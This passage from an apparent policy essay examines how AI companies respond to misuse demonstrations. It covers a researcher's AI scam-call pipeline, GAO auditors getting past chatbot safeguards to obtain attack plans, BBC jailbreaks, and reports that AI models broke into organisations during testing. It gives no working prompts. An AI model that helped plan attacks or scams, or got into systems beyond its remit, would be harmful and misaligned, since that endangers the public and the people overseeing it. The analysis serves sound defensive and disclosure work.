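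Failure to reproduce the calls would have been harder to interpret. Brown and Jaycox mention behaviour that appears about once in a hundred tries, and it would take 299 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing that at least once. If a company hosts the model and the researcher supplies the session identifiers, staff have the better option of looking up what the model actually did.

**What did the model add?** The pipeline got the code from 35% of people and the human caller from 25%. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points, so the pipeline may be no more persuasive than a person. Its advantage is cost. If a call costs $0.20 with the pipeline and $1.50 with a person, each code costs $0.57 from the pipeline and $6.00 from the human caller, about ten times as much. Even if the two were equally persuasive, the human caller's codes would cost 7.5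 times as much. The staff should also ask about recorded messages, which cost even less than the pipeline and which the researcher didn't test against it.

Google's older abuse rules rated a report's severity by impact and probability. Impact covered privacy violations, financial loss, other harm and the number of users at risk. Probability covered what the attacker needs beforehand and how likely the victim is to notice. Scam calls can empty a savings account, so their impact is high. Their probability seems medium, because the attacker needs only public information but many people will hang up. Under those rules, the researcher would have earned roughly $3,100 to $5,000.

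The success rate among volunteers does not reliably predict the number of real victims, because the volunteers had agreed to take part and had no money at stake. But even at a 0.5% success rate, an account that made 5,000 calls a day would have 25 victims daily. That justifies prompt action without treating the report as an emergency.

**Is the method public, and is anyone using it?** The researcher has told nobody else, so the company has time to test a remedy. If a video of the pipeline were already circulating, staff should put a temporary limit in place the same day and improve it later. Either way, they should search their records for accounts that behave like the pipeline, since few outsiders can. Finding real fraud would make the case a top priority.

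**Are other companies exposed?** The researcher's pipeline also worked, though less smoothly, with a competitor's model and an open-weight model. The competitor needs a report, which the researcher could send through a shared form. Because of the open-weight model, banks and telephone companies also need a warning, so they can watch for the calls regardless of which model is used.

**Which remedy fits?** The company has four main options:

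| Remedy | Effect here |
|---|---|
| Filter each call | Catches many scams but interrupts many more honest calls |
| Act on accounts | Stops heavy users of the pipeline, though they may open new accounts |
| Limit the product | Slows every new account until the company has checked the customer |
| Do nothing | Reasonable only if the model adds almost nothing |

Suppose the service carries a million calls a day, of which 1,000 are scams from five accounts. A filter that catches 90% of the scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest calls will flag 900 scams and 9,990 honest calls. If the company cut off every flagged call, it would interrupt about 11 honest calls for each scam.

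The same filter works much better for choosing which accounts to review. A scammer's account with 200 calls a day would get about 180 flags, while an honest customer's account with as many calls would average two. Some honest customers will still get many flags, such as a bank's fraud department, whose calls mention stolen money. A person should therefore review the account before closing it. Staff should also check flagged accounts against recent reports, so that they don't ban the researcher who alerted them.

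Criminals could respond by spreading their calls over hundreds of accounts. The company can make that more expensive by setting a low daily limit for new customers and lifting it after an identity check. The best response is probably to combine the limit with account reviews, neither of which requires the model to distinguish fraudulent conversations from honest ones every time.

**Who replies, and by when?** One named person on the fraud team should be responsible for the case, even if the product team builds the remedy. Google warned in its abuse rules that such reports can take longer than a week to assess, because staff have to work out how a real attack would go. A reasonable timetable would be:

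| Deadline | What the researcher receives |
|---|---|
| 3 business days | An acknowledgement and the name of the person responsible |
| 10 business days | The result of the reproduction test, a severity rating and any questions |
| 30 days | Notice that the first limit is working, and which companies still need a warning |
| 50 days | The results of a retest, and comments on any details the talk should leave out |

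The retest should use the researcher's pipeline and a few variations on it. If the company takes no action, it should tell the researcher whether it couldn't reproduce the calls, found too little uplift, or had no workable remedy. The researcher could respond to either of the first two reasons with better evidence. If the company had no remedy, the researcher would know that it was now more urgent to warn banks and telephone companies.

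## How companies answer demonstrations already published

A company that receives a private report can investigate before anyone asks what it did, but once a demonstration is public, it also has to answer customers, journalists and legislators. On 18 November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published the results of covert tests on four companies' chatbots. GAO printed a response letter from each company at the back of its report.

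### GAO's covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools to threaten national security or damage the economy. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how the auditors worked:

1. They consulted experts and chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.
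2. They used usage statistics to find the four most used AI platforms in April 2026, which were Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini.
3. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. They also gave each platform a letter from A to D, which the report uses in place of its name.
4. In spring 2026 they tested each platform once, without telling the companies.
5. They agreed with experts which parts of the resulting plans they could safely check, and then checked them through research, surveillance and interviews.

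Each of the four platforms produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. Safeguards intervened every time by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but the auditors got past them with what GAO calls common techniques. GAO withheld its prompts and the technical instructions it obtained.

Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026). One of the experts was the commander of a big-city bomb squad (ABC News, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, 2026). The plans also contained mistakes, including roads in the wrong place (Mascaro, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, 2026).

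### What the tests show

The tests show that a determined person could get past the safeguards on four leading products and obtain a plan that specialists took seriously. One success per platform is very little evidence of how reliably this could be done. GAO's report says that the sample was not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the news coverage.

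Staff at one company reviewed more than 300 prompts from a single GAO test and told the auditors that about a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections towards something less harmful. Since these shares account for nearly all the prompts, either very few answers were harmful, or the company counted as harmless some answers that became dangerous only in combination.

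Walsh told FedScoop that the breakdown was "almost showing off their safeguards", but that GAO had still got what it was after. That result is the right way to judge the breakdown, because an attacker can tolerate any number of refusals if enough answers get through. Even a safeguard that fails on 1% of prompts will probably fail at least once in 300, and people also learn from each refusal. To stop this kind of tester, a company has to notice the pattern across a conversation or an account rather than rely on refusing most individual requests.

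The random assignment stopped the auditors from matching a platform with the scenario it would handle worst, but four platforms were too few to separate the effect of the scenario from that of the platform. If the two bomb plans had been more detailed than the two grid plans, either could have been the reason. The results therefore can't be used to rank the companies, so GAO lost little by leaving out their names.

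The tests also can't measure model uplift, because nobody in the study tried to write the same plans with a search engine. GAO says that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms assembled it in hours "rather than weeks or months". The uplift is considerable if that is right, but the figure for people without AI is a judgement.

GAO could have measured how much the chatbot helped by giving two similar groups the same 12 hours, one with a chatbot and one with a search engine, and asking experts to score the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If 30% succeeded with the search engine and 60% with the chatbot, the study would need about 42 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also produce dozens of attack plans that somebody would have to keep secret. A harmless task that needs the same skills, such as planning a complicated public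 event from scattered sources, would be safer but less convincing.

GAO concluded that if its auditors had been malicious and had carried out the plans, "we could have caused grave harm". Carrying out the plans would have required getting the materials, building something that works and avoiding arrest, and GAO tested none of these.

### What the companies wrote back

The letters run from one page (SpaceXAI, which makes Grok) to six (Anthropic). News reports quoted a few lines from each and summarised some of the rest:

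| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The finding is doubtful | Anthropic said it could not verify the findings and objected to comparing the models |
| The information was available anyway | The companies objected that GAO had no control group using a search engine |
| The test was not typical | SpaceXAI said GAO's paid US account had a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules |
| The models are newer now | Google said GAO had tested earlier models, and all four said their products had since improved |
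| Other defences exist | All four described several layers of protection, and Anthropic explained its reasoning |
| A specific fault is fixed | None in the published quotations |

Anthropic disputed less than the table suggests. Mascaro quotes it as accepting that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It added that "we take the finding seriously", but complained that it couldn't check this particular result. Whether that complaint is fair depends on what GAO gave the company. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, and the company that went through 300 prompts clearly had a record to work from. A general summary without the conversations would have been much harder to verify.

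The objection about search engines comes from Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which relays reporting by the broadcaster MS NOW. The objection is a valid criticism of any claim about uplift, but it doesn't answer the finding that the safeguards failed, because the companies had built them to refuse exactly this help. A company might reply that it refuses such requests partly out of decency, even when the answer is in a library. That is reasonable, but the company should then say which refusals it relies on to prevent attacks.

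SpaceXAI's point about the account suggests that a free or foreign account might have faced stricter moderation, though GAO didn't test this. It is a weak defence, because the price of a subscription won't stop someone planning a bombing. Payment does help the police identify the customer afterwards, and SpaceXAI would have had a better argument if it had shown that this makes up for the lighter moderation.

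Google's claim about earlier models is probably true but proves little by itself. GAO's audit lasted from December 2025 to October 2026, and AI companies release new models every few months, so a company can make the same reply to almost any careful audit. To provide evidence, Google would have to run the same conversations on its current model and publish the result.

*Google Gemini and Grok handed BBC bomb-making tips* (Cawley, 8 December 2026) reported that the BBC had used jailbreaks to get bomb-making instructions from the two chatbots, and that licensed experts found the instructions worked. This wasn't a retest, because different people asked different questions, and Gemini and Grok may well have become harder to fool since the spring. But the BBC's result does mean that a company's statement that it has improved can't be taken as evidence that this no longer happens.

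Anthropic's argument relies on layers of protection. It said it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". If three layers each miss 20% of dangerous requests and fail independently, only 0.8% get past all three, but if one convincing cover story works against every layer, the figure is 20% again. GAO tested complete products, so its auditors had already got past whatever layers protected the answers.

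Some safeguards act only after the model has answered. One platform locked GAO's account after giving it the information, according to Raw Story. That is too late if the information is a recipe, but an attack can take much longer to prepare than to plan, so a company that notices within a day and alerts the police may still prevent it. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), an unsigned blog post, notes that OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. In their published replies, none of the companies say whether anyone there considered referring GAO's auditors, which would have been a good test of this safeguard.

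OpenAI also came closest to announcing a specific change. Its 30 October post giving the number of referrals described new limits on what ChatGPT will say about violence and weapons. GAO had issued its report to Hassan two weeks earlier. The timing suggests a connection, but it doesn't show that the tests led to the limits or that the limits would have stopped the tests.

### A standard for a good answer

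A good answer gives outsiders a way to tell whether the problem is smaller than it was. It has five parts:

1. **Reproduce the result.** The company reruns the demonstration or finds the original session in its records, and says what it found.
2. **Say what it fixed and what it can't fix.** A company can add a filter for one kind of request. It can't make a model able to tell every honest chemist from a liar.
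3. **Warn other companies** whose products may have the same weakness.
4. **Let the tester retest**, with the original method and with variations on it.
5. **Leave the tester's account alone**, or restore it once the company knows that the testing was in good faith.

The published replies to GAO meet little of this:

| Part | Record in the GAO case |
|---|---|
| Reproduce | One company analysed the prompts; Anthropic said it could not verify the findings |
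| Fixed and not fixed | General claims of improvement; Anthropic acknowledged a lasting limit |
| Warn others | GAO had already approached all four |
| Retest | No invitation quoted |
| Account | One locked, after the platform had given the information |

The company shouldn't be faulted for locking the account. Nobody there knew that the user was a government auditor, and a user who spends hours asking about explosives ought to be locked out. The standard applies once the company learns who was testing. Companies have also suspended researchers they could have identified, which is harder to excuse.

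GAO made some other parts of a company's response difficult. It tested in secret, hid which platform had produced which plan, and withheld its prompts from the public. The secrecy was necessary because a company that knew about a test could have watched the account more closely, and withholding the prompts was also sensible. But a company can't rerun a conversation it has never seen, so a tester who wants a good response should privately give each company the session details for its own product.

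With those details, one of the four companies could have written something like: "We found the session. We have changed how we handle repeated requests of this kind. We replayed the conversation 59 times on the current model and it gave no dangerous help." By the earlier calculation, that result would put the failure rate for the conversation below 5%. The company should add that a new cover story might still work, and invite GAO to try one. Such a letter would not help an attacker much.

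### Why companies say less

The best reason for a company to reply vaguely is that an exact reply can guide the next attacker. If a company announces how many refusals will get an account suspended, people will stop just short of that number. This is a good reason for keeping thresholds and filter rules private, but not for omitting whether the company reproduced the result, when it made a change, or how often the original method still works.

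A company may also fear that its words will be used against it. Hassan, who is due to lead the Senate committee on homeland security in 2027, has promised hearings on AI safety. She wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards and to make companies report illegal activity to the police. A lawyer would probably advise against admitting in writing that a product had helped to plan a bombing. The fear is realistic, but all four companies have already conceded in general terms that people can extract dangerous information from their products. Saying how they responded would add little to their risk and might reduce it.

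Some problems have no complete fix, and a company may prefer to talk about progress rather than say so. Walsh told FedScoop that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology", and Anthropic came close to agreeing in its letter. Such admissions should count in a company's favour, because customers and legislators can plan around a known limit.

A company can also think that a demonstration has caused an overreaction. On 12 June 2026 the US government took action against Anthropic after somebody demonstrated how to jailbreak its models, according to the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disabled the models for all customers to comply with the government's directive, but said the concern did not warrant such a step. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives signed a letter about the directive, and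 a group of executives asked the government to lift it, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

A jailbreak alone is weak evidence for disabling a model that many people use legitimately. But a company that replies only that this is "not warranted" gives people little reason to agree. Usually only the company can say how often the jailbreak worked, what help it produced, and whether anyone had used it for harm. If it wants people to accept that a response was disproportionate, it should give them those facts.

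### Warnings between companies

GAO tested four companies together, so all four heard about the weakness at about the same time. Most testers try one or two products, and other companies then rely on the tester, or the company that received the report, to tell them.

One company's disclosure can prompt another to check its own models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. Anthropic then searched the records of more than 141,000 test runs and found that its own models had broken into three organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). These were accidents during testing, not misuse by outsiders.

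Members of Congress later complained, in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, that the earliest incident dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which the members took as a sign that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught the incidents. They may be right, though Anthropic did act on a competitor's bad news within two days and publish its own about a week later. It is still worrying that the search took a public announcement to prompt, because Anthropic might have had no reason to look if OpenAI had kept quiet.

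Companies can use the Frontier Model Forum to privately share details that they would never publish. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers only members, however, and outsiders can't see what they exchange. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of such sharing, perhaps because outsiders can't see it or perhaps because it rarely happens.

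A company can settle that doubt for a particular demonstration, without revealing anything sensitive, by stating which other developers it has warned and when. The tester can then contact any developer not named, such as the maker of an open-weight model outside the forum.

### Companies' own misuse reports

Several AI companies publish reports on people they have caught misusing their products. For example, Google has described malware that calls on language models. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help.

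Unlike GAO's tests, these reports provide evidence of real use, including plans that did not succeed. Defenders can also learn from them which kinds of criminals are using AI systems and for which parts of their work.

The weakness is that a company can describe only the misuse it has detected, and it chooses which of those cases to publish. A foiled missile project makes its safeguards look better than a fraud that ran for six months before anyone noticed. The published cases are therefore good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen, but poor evidence about which kinds are most common or how often the safeguards work.

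Totals have the same problem. If OpenAI referred every dangerous case it found to the police, 200 referrals could mean it caught half of 400 cases or 1% of 20,000. A higher number next quarter could come from more misuse, better detection or a lower threshold for calling the police. Companies could make their totals easier to interpret by also reporting how many accounts they examined and how they chose those accounts. Anthropic did part of this in July, when it reported how many test runs it had searched along with the three incidents it found, or about one incident per 47,000 runs.

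Outside evidence, such as police files, court records and victims' accounts, can reveal some of what companies leave out because it doesn't depend on a company's decision to publish. For example, authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, ABC News reports. But this evidence is also incomplete, because it mostly covers plans that somebody carried out.

Companies mostly publish misuse reports on their own schedule and on subjects they choose, so the reports rarely answer a particular demonstration. After GAO's tests, for example, each company could have responded by searching its records for other accounts that had followed the same pattern of requests, and publishing how many it found, over what period, and what it did about them. A low number would be reassuring only if the search could find the auditors' own account, which the company could easily check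 first and report with the result.
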